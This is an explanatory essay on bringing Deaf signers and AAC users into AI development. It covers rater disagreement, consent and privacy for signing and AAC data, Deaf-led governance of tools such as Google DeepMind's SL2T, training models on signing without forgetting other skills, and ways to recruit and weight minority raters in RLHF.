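Here that gives (0.73 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest on physical danger and stereotyping. It was only 0.09 on pity, so one annotator's judgment that an answer was pitying barely helps predict the other's. Each annotator also tended to give the highest harm ratings to prompts in the categories closest to their own disability.

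Deaf people don't seem to agree with each other any more than this. Among the people who looked for ableism in the GPT-4o story about deafness, a similar measure of agreement was 0.31. Across the seven disability groups, it ranged from 0.18 for reduced mobility to 0.40 for intellectual or learning disabilities. A developer that recruits a single Deaf rater can't tell which of her ratings other Deaf people would share.

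Deaf people disagree on principle about some subjects, such as AI translation. *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies* (Tang and Piper, 2026) describes how many fear that it will undermine rights they fought hard for, while others hope that it will spare them the work of requesting and dealing with interpreters. If a model suggests using an AI translator for a job interview, one Deaf rater may see a practical tip and another a threat to her right to an interpreter. Cochlear implants for deaf babies would probably divide Deaf raters in a similar way. A reward model's score for an answer on such questions could depend on which Deaf people the developer recruited.

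Signers may also disagree with a developer about what makes a translation good. Tang and Piper interviewed 13 deaf people in China who make signed videos for deaf and hearing viewers. These creators combined signing with captions, speech and images, and adapted their videos to viewers with different languages and cultures, rather than simply converting Chinese into signing or the reverse. A rater with this experience might mark down an accurate translation because it would mean little to its audience. However, Tang and Piper asked the creators about their own work and did not have them rate a model's output.

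### Models that play disabled people

A developer who can't find Deaf raters might ask a model to play the part of one. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) tested a related use of role play. They had three older models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral, write social media posts as people with various disabilities, including deafness. They compared 360 posts from each model with about 1,250 that disabled people had written on Reddit.

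Software classified at least 96 per cent of each model's posts as positive, but 53 per cent of the Reddit posts as negative. The models often used words such as "journey", "grateful" and "community". Reddit users wrote more about pain, doctors, jobs and money. A classifier found no sign of depression in any of GPT-4o mini's posts, even those it wrote as a person with depression.

Some of this contrast comes from the set-up. The models had to introduce themselves, which invites cheerfulness, while people often go to Reddit with a problem. One of the six Reddit forums was about depression. Software that scores the emotional tone of words can also misread irony and dark humour. The gap is so large that these explanations probably don't account for all of it. It may be smaller in current models.

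A simulated deaf rater with the same positive bias might rate answers too highly. But Bombieri and colleagues also cite a study in which models answering questionnaires as disabled people reported less education, lower incomes and less satisfying lives, in line with stereotypes. Role play can therefore make disabled people's lives look too good in one task and too bad in another, so a developer can't fix it with a single correction. Neither task involved rating answers. To test a simulated rater directly, a developer could have the model predict how a group of Deaf people will rate each answer, then compare the predictions with their actual ratings.

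### AAC users

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports that earlier research with AAC users found language models can both help and hinder their communication. Weinberg, Valencia and their colleagues, for example, studied models that help AAC users write their own messages. Someone who rejects a suggested sentence because it doesn't sound like her may still be happy with the same model's answer about train times.

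AAC users might rate answers differently for practical reasons. Suppose a model responds to a vague request with three clarifying questions. A fast typist can reply in seconds and may like the more precise answer that follows. Someone who composes 5 words a minute would need three minutes in total to answer each question in five words, and might prefer the model to guess.

But AAC users might instead prefer a chatbot that asks questions, if they could answer with "yes", "no" or the number of an option. Some of the disabled people in focus groups run by Gadiraju and colleagues wanted the chatbot to ask them questions, because answering seemed like less work than rewording their own prompts. A developer could test this with AAC users by giving them three versions of the same answer, one that guesses, one that asks open questions and one that offers numbered choices, and having them rate each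 after using it with their own device.

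## Who should control signing and AAC data?

Signing data is hard to anonymise because a signer's face both identifies her and carries part of her grammar. AAC logs are also hard to anonymise, since someone's daily messages can identify her even without her name. The Deaf organisations with detailed published positions want developers to get signers' consent, pay them and share decisions with them, but they don't ask for a ban on sign language AI. Google DeepMind consulted Deaf organisations on SL2T but did not say in its announcement that they could stop a release.

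### Why blurring the face isn't enough

To protect a hearing caller's privacy, a company can keep a transcript of the call and delete the audio. ASL has no widely used written form, so deleting the video deletes the only full record of what was signed. Blurring the signer's face would hide the raised eyebrows that turn "You are ready" into a question.

It may not hide the signer either. *Exploring Collection of Sign Language Datasets* (Bragg, Koller and colleagues, 2020) points out that Deaf communities are small and their members often know each other. Being identified can also reveal that someone is deaf, and some doctors and employers turn Deaf people away.

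The researchers ran a ten-minute web study in English and ASL to find out whether filters would make people more willing to contribute. Participants signed HELLO while watching themselves on a webcam, with or without a filter. The researchers then told them that nothing had been recorded and asked whether they would have let various organisations use a recording to make apps respond to ASL.

Bragg and colleagues cautiously conclude that signers may have privacy concerns and that filters, especially blurred faces and expressive avatars, may affect their willingness to take part. But a single greeting reveals very little, and someone might happily donate HELLO but refuse to donate a conversation with her sister about a miscarriage. People who worry a lot about privacy may also avoid a web study that uses their camera, so the study could underestimate these concerns.

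In the same paper's tests, a model trained on a lot of filtered video sometimes recognised signing better than one trained on a smaller amount of unfiltered video. Filters could therefore make up for any accuracy they lose if they attracted enough extra contributors. However, a model can get better at recognising signs while still missing grammatical cues such as a raised eyebrow, so a higher recognition score wouldn't show that the filters had preserved the grammar.

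Google's phones send points on the signer's body, instead of video, to the SL2T translator. This hides her skin, clothes and living room, but keeps the rhythm and size of her movements, which a friend might recognise. The points must also contain her message for SL2T to translate it, so anyone who obtained them and had a similar translator could read it too, including any names and addresses she had fingerspelled.

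Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't explain how long the server keeps the points or whether the company trains on them. Android Authority's *Gboard could soon be able to understand sign language* (2026), published before the launch, also describes a system that keeps the video on the phone and shares gesture data with Google's cloud. Keeping the video on the phone protects users, but some may take it to mean that their signing stays there too.

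Other filters involve similar trade-offs. The software behind SignNet-1M can replace a signer's face but doesn't change how she moves. *SignEval 2026 Challenge Results* (Hasanaath, 2026) describes a contest to recognise signs from radar alone, partly for use in hospitals. Radar captures no picture of the face, but the contest covers only single signs, which need far less facial grammar than sentences do.

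Boston University's Deaf Center describes signing data as "impossible to anonymize", which seems right for any record detailed enough to translate. Filters can make a signer harder to identify, but using her data still requires her consent.

### Video from the web and video from volunteers

YouTube-ASL includes signing from more than 2,500 channels. According to A11y Paradise's *Sign Language and Technology*, Sem-Lex has over 84,000 videos from 41 deaf signers, all of whom gave informed consent. That is about 2,000 videos per signer. Collecting video from the web reaches many more people, who choose their own signs and subjects, but the Sem-Lex signers knew what they were contributing to.

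A Deaf woman who posted a recipe video in 2015 agreed to let people watch it, but she probably didn't imagine that it would help train a machine translator. Deleting the video removes it from later downloads of YouTube-ASL, but not from copies researchers already have or models they have already trained.

She may not even control the video. The owners of three YouTube channels could give permission for almost everyone in OpenASL without asking any of the signers. Television interpreters are in the same position if the broadcaster owns the footage.

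*Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Venade, 2025), a report for the European Union of the Deaf, would require developers to get informed consent before collecting data and fresh consent for any use beyond the original purpose. Developers would also have to pay signers based on how long, how widely and for what purpose the data is used. Collecting public videos without contacting the signers would meet neither the consent nor the payment requirement.

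Google could afford to pay for signing on SL2T's scale, but few university teams could. At a hypothetical rate of $50 an hour, 100,000 hours of signing would cost $5 million. If each hour of video also took five hours of preparation, as it did for FLEURS-ASL, the cost would be $30 million, not including staff, checking and translation. Recruitment might be a bigger obstacle than money, since even 1,000 signers would have to record 100 hours each.

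Not all signers would need to visit a studio. *Exploring Collection of Sign Language Videos through Crowdsourcing* (Bragg, Glasser and colleagues, 2022) tested tasks that signers could do online, partly to reach more varied people in real-world settings. Crowdsourcing can combine some of the variety of web video with explicit consent, though people may sign differently for a task than they would when chatting with friends.

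Individual consent also doesn't cover people who are affected by a project but never contributed to it. Suppose 40 signers accept the risks of helping to build a signing avatar, and a hospital then uses it instead of interpreters. Deaf patients who had never heard of the project would have to live with the result. A Deaf organisation with the power to veto the project could protect those patients, but it could also block a signer who wants to contribute.

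In *The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets* (2021), Bragg, Caselli and colleagues ask whether signing data belongs to the people filmed, the university or company that collected the videos, or deaf people more generally. The nine authors, four of them deaf, deliberately leave the question open. One way to make progress is to separate the recording from the language. A signer has a strong claim to decide what happens to a video of herself. Nobody can reasonably claim to own ASL and forbid others to learn it, but Deaf people as a group can still claim a say over systems that will affect them.

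### Who controls an AAC user's messages

A week of messages in an AAC log might include a carer's name, a medicine and an argument about money, even though the log doesn't show the user's face. Deleting the names may not be enough to hide the user's identity if only one speech-device user in town writes about both wheelchair rugby and a particular church.

Deleting the log doesn't always help either. The model Weinberg trained on his own messages generated references to his religious background in small talk, and it could have done so even if he had destroyed the log right after training.

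A signer normally knows when a camera is pointing at her, but a speech device can record its user's messages in the background. A parent, school or therapist may have chosen the device's settings, and the user may depend on these same people and complain about them in her messages. Some of the autistic adults Martin and Nagalakshmi interviewed worried about this.

Keeping the data with the user would reduce these risks. In *Disclaimer and Position Statement on the Ethics and Practice of AI*, Steuber describes building models from the past messages of adults with degenerative conditions, and says such systems can now run on many users' own computers. A woman with ALS could then get suggestions in her own style without giving a company her private conversations. But general-purpose models won't learn from messages that never leave her computer, so AAC users' messages would remain scarce in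 training data.

Her consent could also become less free over time. She might agree to let the model use her data while she can still type easily, then come to rely on it so much that withdrawing her data would mean losing her fastest way to communicate. A developer who promises that users can withdraw their data at any time would have to say what they can use instead.

Many AAC users can't read a consent form. *Making my voice and owning its future*, by Preece, Sullivan and colleagues, shows one way to share control over a text with someone who doesn't read. Preece, the first author, uses AAC. The team combined sentences Preece had composed earlier with things said in their discussions into sections of about 100 words. They read each section together and rewrote it until Preece was satisfied. A developer could go through a consent agreement in the same way, though it would take much longer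 than asking someone to tick a box.

This method works only with someone who can understand a sentence and object to it. For people who don't use words or symbols, a relative or guardian usually has to decide. That person may have good reasons to agree. A mother, for example, may want strangers to understand her son, but her decision might also expose recordings of his distress to people he will never meet.

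AAC users also want more control over research. Blasko, Light and colleagues (2025) write in *Nothing about AAC users without AAC users* that nondisabled professionals have largely set the priorities for AAC research, technology and training, with little or no involvement from the people who need AAC. They call for AAC users to take leadership roles and participate fully.

The case for collective control is somewhat different for AAC users than for Deaf signers. Deaf signers in Britain share a language that a bad model could misrepresent, while AAC users there mostly share English with everyone else and have a set of barriers in common. AAC users have a good claim to help decide how companies design and test AAC, but less reason to want a say over one another's messages. Leaders who can type fluently may have little idea what a symbol user wants, so a committee would need both fluent typists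 and symbol users.

### The case for collecting more

People who want to collect more data base their case on what signers lack now. Google DeepMind aims for "full parity with spoken and written languages" and reports that its method lets translation improve directly with more data. Bragg and colleagues warned in 2021 that deaf people could fall further behind as hearing people got better speech recognition and translation.

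Delaying sign language translation tools while researchers negotiate a perfect consent agreement leaves some Deaf people without help they need. A Deaf man who can't get an interpreter for a month might reasonably prefer an imperfect translator now, at least for simple questions such as when the pharmacy closes.

Stronger protection for signers than for writers isn't necessarily unequal treatment, because signers take a bigger risk. A typical blog post doesn't show the writer's face, and English has far too many writers for most of them to recognise each other. There is still a fairness argument for using public video without individual permission. Developers have trained models on vast amounts of public writing without asking each writer, so if they need permission only for signing, hearing people's languages will keep their enormous lead.

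Signers' exclusion is a convincing reason to collect more signing data, but a much weaker reason to collect it without consent, especially for companies that could afford to pay.

### The case for Deaf leadership

Venade's report sets out 14 principles for developers, including working with deaf communities throughout a project, representing regional and minority varieties, and using AI to complement interpreters rather than replace them. Developers would need separate written permission to copy a signer's face or signing style in an avatar.

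Deaf leadership has practical as well as moral advantages. A hearing engineer might throw out a regional sign as a mistake. A11y Paradise's *ASL Educators' Perspectives on AI for Enhancing Student Learning* summarises research in which ASL teachers called for Deaf-led data collection, partly because they feared AI would treat ASL as English in signs and ignore Black ASL. People who know these varieties can spot what the data is missing before training begins.

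Some of the principles would be hard to apply together. One forbids edits that distort a recording's meaning, which could rule out blurring faces to protect privacy. Another requires data from native signers, but using only their data would leave out the many deaf people who learned to sign late. Some signers would also find it easier to give permission in a signed video than in writing.

In Britain, Hickman, Hagerty and Powell (2025), in *BSL Is Not for Sale*, focus on the public bodies that buy sign language AI. The title sounds like a call to refuse, but the report from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy is about how to buy such systems properly. It identifies five harms:

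- inaccurate translations that cause communication to break down
- treating BSL as simplified English
- exposing Deaf children to incorrect signing
- displacing interpreters and translators
- loss of trust in public services

Hickman and colleagues want Deaf linguists to be involved in design and testing, suppliers to disclose their training data, and an independent body with a Deaf majority to provide oversight. They say a public body should ask whether AI is suitable at all before buying anything, and should have to publish yearly performance reports in BSL if it goes ahead.

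They argue that the law already requires meaningful Deaf involvement. The UN disability convention, quoted in the report's foreword, requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people through their organisations. This strongly supports involving Deaf people from the start, but it does not give them a majority of votes. The case for majority control depends more on the evidence that Deaf people have often been consulted only after engineers had made the important decisions.

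The report also claims that better governance can mitigate every harm it identifies. That seems optimistic. A Deaf-led board could keep a bad avatar off a hospital website, but it couldn't by itself supply interpreters in areas that have too few. The board might also approve a good system that still leads managers to cut interpreting budgets.

### The case for refusing

The argument for refusing to contribute data is that a well-made tool can still be used for the wrong purpose. If a hearing manager wants the cheapest way to meet an accessibility duty, better data will make the tool a more convincing replacement for interpreters. Signers who contribute would then be helping to weaken a service they rely on.

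Venade's report describes companies promoting avatars and automatic translation as cheaper alternatives to professional interpreters. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn of a two-tier system, in which some deaf people get good human interpreting while others have to make do with inadequate tools. They want developers to monitor the effects on interpreters and deaf professionals, and to give users a way to complain or opt out.

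None of these works measures how many interpreting jobs AI has displaced. The concern is plausible because there is an obvious financial incentive to replace interpreters, but AI could also handle short exchanges that nobody would have booked an interpreter for. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need to track interpreter bookings before and after a clinic introduces AI, how many Deaf patients came, and whether they got the interpreter they asked for.

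Refusal would also hurt some people more than others. A Deaf professional who writes fluent English and has an interpreter at work loses little by waiting. Someone who finds written English hard and lives far from the nearest interpreter could lose a lot, though a bad tool would also harm her most.

### Who speaks for signers

The organisations' positions are less independent than they look. Joseph Murray, president of the World Federation of the Deaf, co-signed the foreword to the British report, and Venade also thanks him. Both reports include thanks to Tom Lichy of the British Deaf Association. Signly, whose technology is meant to support human translators, funded Venade's fellowship and reviewed a version of the British report. The company could benefit from rules that favour keeping humans involved. The organisations' agreement is therefore weak evidence of what most signers think, though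 these ties don't make their arguments wrong.

The international survey by Atwell and colleagues also doesn't establish how many signers would choose to scale up, share control or refuse. Its 42 responses give reasons and concerns from different places, but they are too few to estimate those numbers.

Deaf people and developers are now discussing these questions directly. Boston University's *The First SLxAI Summit on Sign Language Technology* describes an April 2026 meeting of 220 participants, most of them Deaf, from 14 countries. Teams from Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA attended. The programme covered how to handle data and who holds power when the technology reaches users, but the university's account mentions no joint decisions. According to Gallaudet University's *Where Gallaudet stands at the intersection of sign language and artificial intelligence*, SLxAI aims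 to adopt formal bylaws and set accessibility standards.

A separate coalition, Co-SET (2024), brings together Deaf organisations, universities and sign language associations to develop standards for technology. Gallaudet University reports that the coalition has since helped produce a toolkit for people deciding whether to use AI for interpreting. These groups can make it easier for a company to find informed Deaf partners, but the company can still ignore their standards unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

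### How much control Google has shared

Sam Sepah, a Deaf Google employee, conceived Google DeepMind's SL2T project. Deaf partners helped collect data, Deaf users took part in evaluations, and Deaf experts helped assess its impact. The company also set up the AI Sign Language Advisory Committee, which includes Deaf organisations from around the world and subject specialists.

Google DeepMind describes this as "participatory governance" in which communities "directly influence" its priorities. But its announcement doesn't name the committee's members, give the proportion who are Deaf or explain what happens when they object. "Influence" could mean anything from making comments to blocking a launch. Here is how the announcement compares with some of Venade's principles:

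| What Venade's report asks for | What Google DeepMind's announcement describes |
|---|---|
| Informed consent, renewed for new uses | Data collection with Deaf partners, but no consent terms |
| Fair pay for signers | No details |
| Collaboration with deaf communities | Deaf involvement from conception to impact assessment |
| Tests for overlapping kinds of discrimination | Work on fairness for left-handed signers, but no results by ethnicity or region |
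| Accountability for harm | A joint report on capabilities and limitations, but no complaints procedure |

The joint impact report is a promising part of this arrangement. Google DeepMind wrote it with the committee for the release of SL2T 1.0 in two apps, and plans to do the same for all major sign language releases. Co-authors can refuse to put their names to a misleading account, which gives them more leverage than people who only answer questions have. But organisations that have endorsed a report may find it harder to criticise the product later.

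The tool's purpose is less clear. Despite the "low-stakes" warning that Glenn quotes, Google DeepMind invites people in its announcement to search the web, draft documents, have Gemini carry out tasks and sign replies in conversation. Any of these could be low-stakes or high-stakes, since a document, for example, might be a shopping list or a benefits appeal. The announcement describes no technical limit on what people can sign about.

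Hickman and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between translation that someone can check before it is sent and live interpreting. In their September 2025 report, they judged that AI could not yet interpret live reliably. SL2T now does both, but only from ASL to English. A signer who drafts an email can correct it before sending, but when she signs to a receptionist through Live Transcribe, the receptionist may act on a mistake before she notices it.

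Schenck (2026) reports in *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter* that Google extended the feature to some Samsung and Motorola phones and more Pixels on 1 December 2026. The August announcement doesn't define a "major" release, so it is unclear whether extending it to many more phones would require another joint report.

The British proposals wouldn't cover this kind of expansion well, because they apply when a public body buys an AI system. Google provides SL2T at no extra charge on phones that people buy themselves. If a clinic stops booking interpreters because its Deaf patients have these phones, the proposed checks on suppliers might never apply, since the clinic hasn't bought any AI.

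## What would training and feedback have to change?

Developers would have to make models accept signing, design rating work that signers and AAC users can do, recruit these raters deliberately, and combine ratings so that other raters don't simply outvote them. Several teams have built and tested ways to add signing to language models. The changes to rating mostly address the barriers that keep people out of this work, and it is much less certain how these changes would affect a finished model.

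### A translator in front of the model, or signing inside it

SL2T turns signing into English before Gemini receives it, so the signer can read and correct the English, one translator can serve any text model, and whatever makes Gemini more accurate also helps people who sign to it. But Gemini can't recover what the translator drops. If a woman traces the outline of a rash on her arm and the translator writes "I have a rash on my arm", Gemini may ask how big it is, although she has just shown it.

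More is lost if the reply has to be signed too. *SignGPT* tested this kind of chain, with a small Llama model in the middle, on 1,000 signed questions. Twelve Deaf signers rated the replies an average of 4.35 out of 5 for smooth movement but 3.67 for answering the question.

In one failure, the system correctly recognised a question about whether a pain had a colour, and the Llama model wrote a reply about the colour blue. When another model translated the signed reply back into English, the result was instructions for using a paintbrush. The back-translation may have caused part of that error. A stronger language model would write better replies, but it couldn't fix errors made when those replies are turned into signing.

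The alternative is to train the language model itself on signing. İnan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) did this in *SignAlignLM*, using two open models and about 7,000 sentences from the German weather forecasts in PHOENIX14T. They trained Llama 3 to translate glosses into German, and LLaVA 1.5, which accepts images, to translate video into German. On BLEU-1, which counts the words a translation shares with the reference, Llama 3 scored 27.1 and LLaVA 12.8.

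LLaVA had scored only 2.1 before training, so it did learn something. But it received one frame in every 50. At 25 frames a second, that is one frame every two seconds, which will miss many signs completely. The low score is therefore weak evidence against training on video.

It is also unclear whether training raised Llama 3's score by about 15 points or not at all. İnan and colleagues report 27.1 for the trained model. For the original model, they report 12.1 in one comparison and 27.1 when the prompt contained one example translation.

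Glosses are also a poor way to build a model that accepts signing, because a person has to write them first. İnan and colleagues cite an average of 24 hours for a Deaf annotator to gloss 15 minutes of the forecasts. At that rate, glossing the 100,000 hours behind SL2T would take 9.6 million hours of work.

An ordinary video model may be a bad starting point for developers who train on video directly. *SignRAG* reports that one such model, VideoLLaMA2, did much worse than a system designed for signing, even after being trained on signing. It attributes this to the model's image-processing component, which wasn't built for such fine detail. *OneSign* (2026) describes a compromise in which the same language model handles signing and text, but sends each through its own set of specialised sub-networks as well as one they share. This avoids assuming that a stretch of signing and a written word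 can be processed identically.

### Adding signing without losing other skills

Training a model on something new can make it worse at what it already did well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. No company would accept a version of Gemini that had learned ASL but could no longer write code, so this could determine whether general models learn to sign.

İnan and colleagues tested Llama 3 on three English benchmarks of reasoning and common sense. Its scores fell after it had trained only on glosses. They then mixed in an equal amount of ordinary questions and answers, mainly in English, and found only minor forgetting. Mixed training tries to reduce this total:

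mixed error = α × error on ordinary text + (1 − α) × error on signing

Here α is the share of ordinary text, about 0.5. Damage to the model's English now raises the mixed error, so training discourages it. But the model can still forget some English. If the error on ordinary text rises from 2 to 3 while the error on signing falls from 8 to 4, the mixed error still falls from 5 to 3.5.

The mixture may have made the model somewhat worse with glosses, since BLEU-1 fell from 27.1 to 22.7. But ROUGE, another measure of overlap with the reference, rose slightly, from 0.275 to 0.294.

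Developers can also limit forgetting by choosing which parts of a model to change. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught models five skills, including counting, telling the time and identifying birds, and checked them on eight other tests. Changing the whole language model raised scores on the new skills by 31.8 points but lowered scores on the other tests by 23.3. Changing only the attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different parts of its input, raised the new-skill scores by 24.9 points and lowered the others by 0.6.

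Zhu and colleagues also found that some of the lost ability came back when the model learned a different skill. Much of the apparent forgetting was a bias in the output. For example, a model trained on counting became too likely to produce numbers when describing a picture. None of the five skills was signing, though, and learning a whole sign language may require deeper changes to the model than learning to count.

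The order of training may also matter. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) describes four models that learned seven tasks one after another and lost 4.7 to 10.4 points on earlier ones. Forgetting was far worse when the models learned to draw 19 particular subjects from a few pictures each. In one model, a quality score for images of the first subject fell from 0.81 to 0.09. A developer who added small signed languages one at a time might see similar forgetting, which is another reason to train on many together, as Google DeepMind did for SL2T.

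For now, a translator seems the better choice for most developers, because it already works reasonably well for ASL and requires no changes to the main model. Training the main model on signing has more potential, but the developer would have to repeat the work for each new generation of the model. As a compromise, the translator could also pass on its second and third guesses, so the main model could use the conversation to choose between "prey" and "grey".

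Both designs need large amounts of well-translated signing, and neither changes which answers the reward model scores highly. A model could understand ASL perfectly and still give the long, formal answers that hearing raters prefer.

### Rating work that people can do

A Deaf rater should be able to watch the instructions in her own signed language and sign her reasons. *SignGPT* shows that signers can produce ratings in useful quantities. Its 12 Deaf participants gave 12,000 ratings over a month. They worked remotely, chose their own hours, and were told to rate only when rested and attentive. They compared two systems without knowing which was which, and three people rated each reply. All were aged 20 to 30 and had used ASL for at least ten years, so the study doesn't show whether the set-up would suit older people or recent learners.

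Those raters were judging signed replies. When the replies are written, raters who see only an interpreter's ASL version aren't judging the model's English. The developer could keep the English on screen, offer the ASL as an aid, and record which version each rater used. A rater who needs the ASL every time is still showing the developer that the English was too hard.

Reasons given in sign language cost more than typed ones because a bilingual person has to translate them, and the video shows the rater's face. A developer could ask for reasons on only one pair in ten and let raters choose between signing and typing.

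For AAC users, the main changes are to the rating interface. It could show two short answers at a time, with large buttons that work by eye gaze or a single switch. It should have an undo button, save progress automatically and never log people out for being slow. A list of common reasons, such as "too long" or "asks me to type too much", would let raters explain a choice without writing a sentence.

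Untimed tasks are fair only if the pay covers the time. Suppose 96 AAC users each compare 100 pairs of answers at three minutes a pair, for $25 an hour:

96 × 100 × 3 / 60 = 480 hours, or $12,000

Raters who took one minute per pair would cost $4,000. The extra $8,000 would be trivial for a leading AI company, though not for a university team with a small grant.

Hourly pay may tempt some raters to work slowly. Comparing each rater's speed with their own usual pace would catch sudden changes without penalizing slow typists. To separate slips from unusual opinions, the developer could show a few pairs of answers again on another day, with the order swapped. A rater who picks the same answer both times probably does prefer it.

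These changes won't help people rate answers if they use neither words nor symbols. A person who uses symbols but can't read would need someone to turn each answer into symbols or read it aloud, which changes what the person is rating.

### Letting signers and AAC users design the task

Even a comfortable interface can collect the wrong feedback. If hearing engineers write the rating form, it may have no box for "assumes I can use the phone". Co-creation means users help decide what to build and how to judge it, as well as supplying data.

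Sign language translation research has rarely involved signers as partners. *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation* (Lepp, Shterionov and colleagues, 2025) rated 111 papers on a scale from −1, where hearing researchers make all the decisions without signers, to 4, where deaf and hearing researchers and other signers work as partners. It placed 83 papers at −1, 13 at 0, 13 at 1 and two at 2, where researchers take signers' opinions seriously but still make the final decisions. In one project rated −1, 11 hearing people learned some ASL signs from a three-hour tutorial and then supplied the signing data.

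"Denigration", the name for level −1, seems harsh for most of those papers. Lepp and colleagues judged that 79 of the 83 had no direct impact on signers. A hearing team that tests a new training method on existing data could be placed at this level without acting against signers' interests.

Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto (2025), in *User Involvement in the Research and Development Life Cycle*, sorted the same papers by stage:

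| Stage | Papers that involved users |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 1 |
| Building the dataset | 22 |
| Designing and training the model | 1 |
| Evaluating the result | 17 |

The biggest missed opportunity to involve signers seems to be in deciding what to build. A signer needs no technical training to say that she wants help with letters from the council rather than another translator for weather forecasts, whereas most signers, like most hearing people, couldn't help choose a model's architecture.

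Data collection also involves decisions that look technical but depend on knowing the language. Miako Villanueva of Gallaudet University argues that deaf signers with ties to deaf communities should decide such things as how to label signs.

The case for co-creation would be stronger with evidence that it produces better systems. The 111 papers don't provide any, because none of them reached the upper levels, leaving nothing to compare. They also come from two earlier reviews that ended around 2023, and exclude papers that weren't free to read. Co-creation takes time, and the signers who can spare months for a project may be unusually well educated. Even so, an hour spent with ten signers before writing a rating form could prevent obvious mistakes.

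### How many raters are enough

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of signers prefer a short answer to a long one. The number of raters needed for 95 per cent confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the true share and e is the margin of error. A share of 0.5 needs the most raters, so it is the safe assumption. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 raters. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, about 384.

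Recruiting signers by random screening is impractical. If 0.15 per cent of Americans mainly sign, a developer would have to screen about 64,000 people (96 / 0.0015) to find 96 signers, and all 96 would have to agree to take part.

| Signers who rate | Margin of error | Americans to screen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 12, as in *SignGPT* | 28 points | 8,000 |
| 52, as in the survey by Huffman and colleagues | 14 points | 35,000 |
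| 96 | 10 points | 64,000 |
| 384 | 5 points | 256,000 |

Developers therefore need to recruit signers through Deaf clubs, schools and associations, for example, with advertisements in ASL. They would similarly need to recruit AAC users through user groups, clinics and device makers. Huffman and colleagues reached 80 deaf and hard of hearing people with a university's resources, so a large company should easily be able to recruit 96 signers.

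The formula assumes a random sample of signers, which targeted recruitment doesn't provide. People who belong to a Deaf association may differ from those who don't. If they do, the true error will be larger than 10 points, and the formula can't show by how much. A developer could set minimum numbers for late learners, Black signers, older people and those with little schooling. But if only 16 of the 96 are late learners, the margin for that group alone is about 25 points.

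Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't solve this. The 12 signers in *SignGPT* each rated hundreds of replies, which shows their own views well but not everybody else's. Comparing two groups also takes more raters than describing one. With 96 signers and 96 hearing non-signers, the margin of error on the difference is 14 points, and reducing it to 10 takes 192 people in each group.

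González Barman and colleagues suggest testing rater pools that slightly over-represent marginalised groups and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. The experiment is a good idea, but slight over-representation is not enough for groups this small. Doubling the share of signers in a pool of 1,000 would raise the expected number from 1.5 to 3. A separate panel makes more sense, and the developer can then decide how much weight to give its ratings.

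### Combining ratings without outvoting the minority

If the developer pools the panel's ratings with everyone else's, the majority will still decide nearly every score. The developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group. If 96 signers each made 200 comparisons, the developer would have 19,200. That may be too few to train a good reward model from scratch, but it could be enough to adjust one already trained on everyone else's comparisons.

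The developer then needs a rule for combining the scores. Here is an invented example in which signers make up 1 per cent of users, and each group's reward model scores three answers out of 10:

| Answer | Other users | Signers | Weighted average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long and fluent | 8 | 3 | 7.95 | 3 |
| B: short, in plain English | 5 | 8 | 5.03 | 5 |
| C: plain summary, then the details | 7 | 7 | 7.00 | 7 |

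The weighted average favours A, which signers dislike. A worst-group rule favours C, because it picks the answer whose lowest group score is highest. Choosing C instead of A lowers other users' score by one point and raises signers' score by four.

The rule looks much less attractive if nobody has thought of C, because it would then choose B over A, taking three points from 99 per cent of users to give five points to 1 per cent. It also assumes that a 3 from one group means the same as a 3 from another. And if a group has few raters, one unusually harsh rater could lower its scores enough to decide the result. A developer could reduce these risks by using the rule only for large, well-measured gaps and treating such gaps as a reason to look for an answer like C.

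Other methods build groups into the training itself. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two of them. A method by Ramesh and colleagues gives priority to the groups whose preferences a model fits worst. "Jury learning", by Gordon and colleagues, models each rater and lets the developer choose whose predicted judgements count, and in what proportion. A developer could fill half the jury with Deaf raters for questions about interpreters and keep the usual mix for questions about cooking.

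Any group model smooths over disagreement inside the group. A "Deaf reward model" would mostly learn an average that few Deaf people hold.

Personalisation avoids this by fitting answers to one user at a time. Someone who has asked for shorter answers gets them, whatever other signers want. The drawback is a loss of privacy, because the system has to know or guess that a user belongs to a group before it can apply that group's reward model. A record that someone is deaf or can't speak could harm her if it reached an insurer or employer. A wrong guess could also be insulting, for example if a Deaf lawyer received simplified English because she had mentioned an interpreter.

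Asking about needs instead of identity would avoid most of this. A chatbot could offer settings such as "plain English", "ask me yes-or-no questions" and "wait until I press send", and store them on the user's device. Hearing people who are learning English might also choose "plain English", so that setting alone wouldn't reveal a disability. But many people never open a settings menu, and those who find written English hardest may be the least likely to.

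### Evidence or representatives

Whether 96 signers are the right people to ask depends on what their ratings are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the **extension** model, raters copy the judgements the developer would make if it had time. Under the **evidence** model, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under the **authority** model, they have a right to help decide because they represent the people affected.

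InstructGPT's developers were open about using raters as an extension of their own judgment. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". On that view, a rater pool without signers is acceptable as long as the raters do what the researchers would have done. A developer who wants to learn from signers has to give up that approach, at least for some questions.

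The same signer could have a different role from one question to the next:

| Question | Role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this advice on booking an interpreter correct? | Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Find out who is right |
| Is the word "mute" offensive? | Evidence about a community's view | A cross-section of Deaf people | Report the share on each side |
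| Should a model recommend AI translation for a job interview? | Authority | A representative panel | Settle it by a fair procedure |
| Should the chatbot use exclamation marks? | Extension | Anyone who follows the instructions | Let the developer decide |

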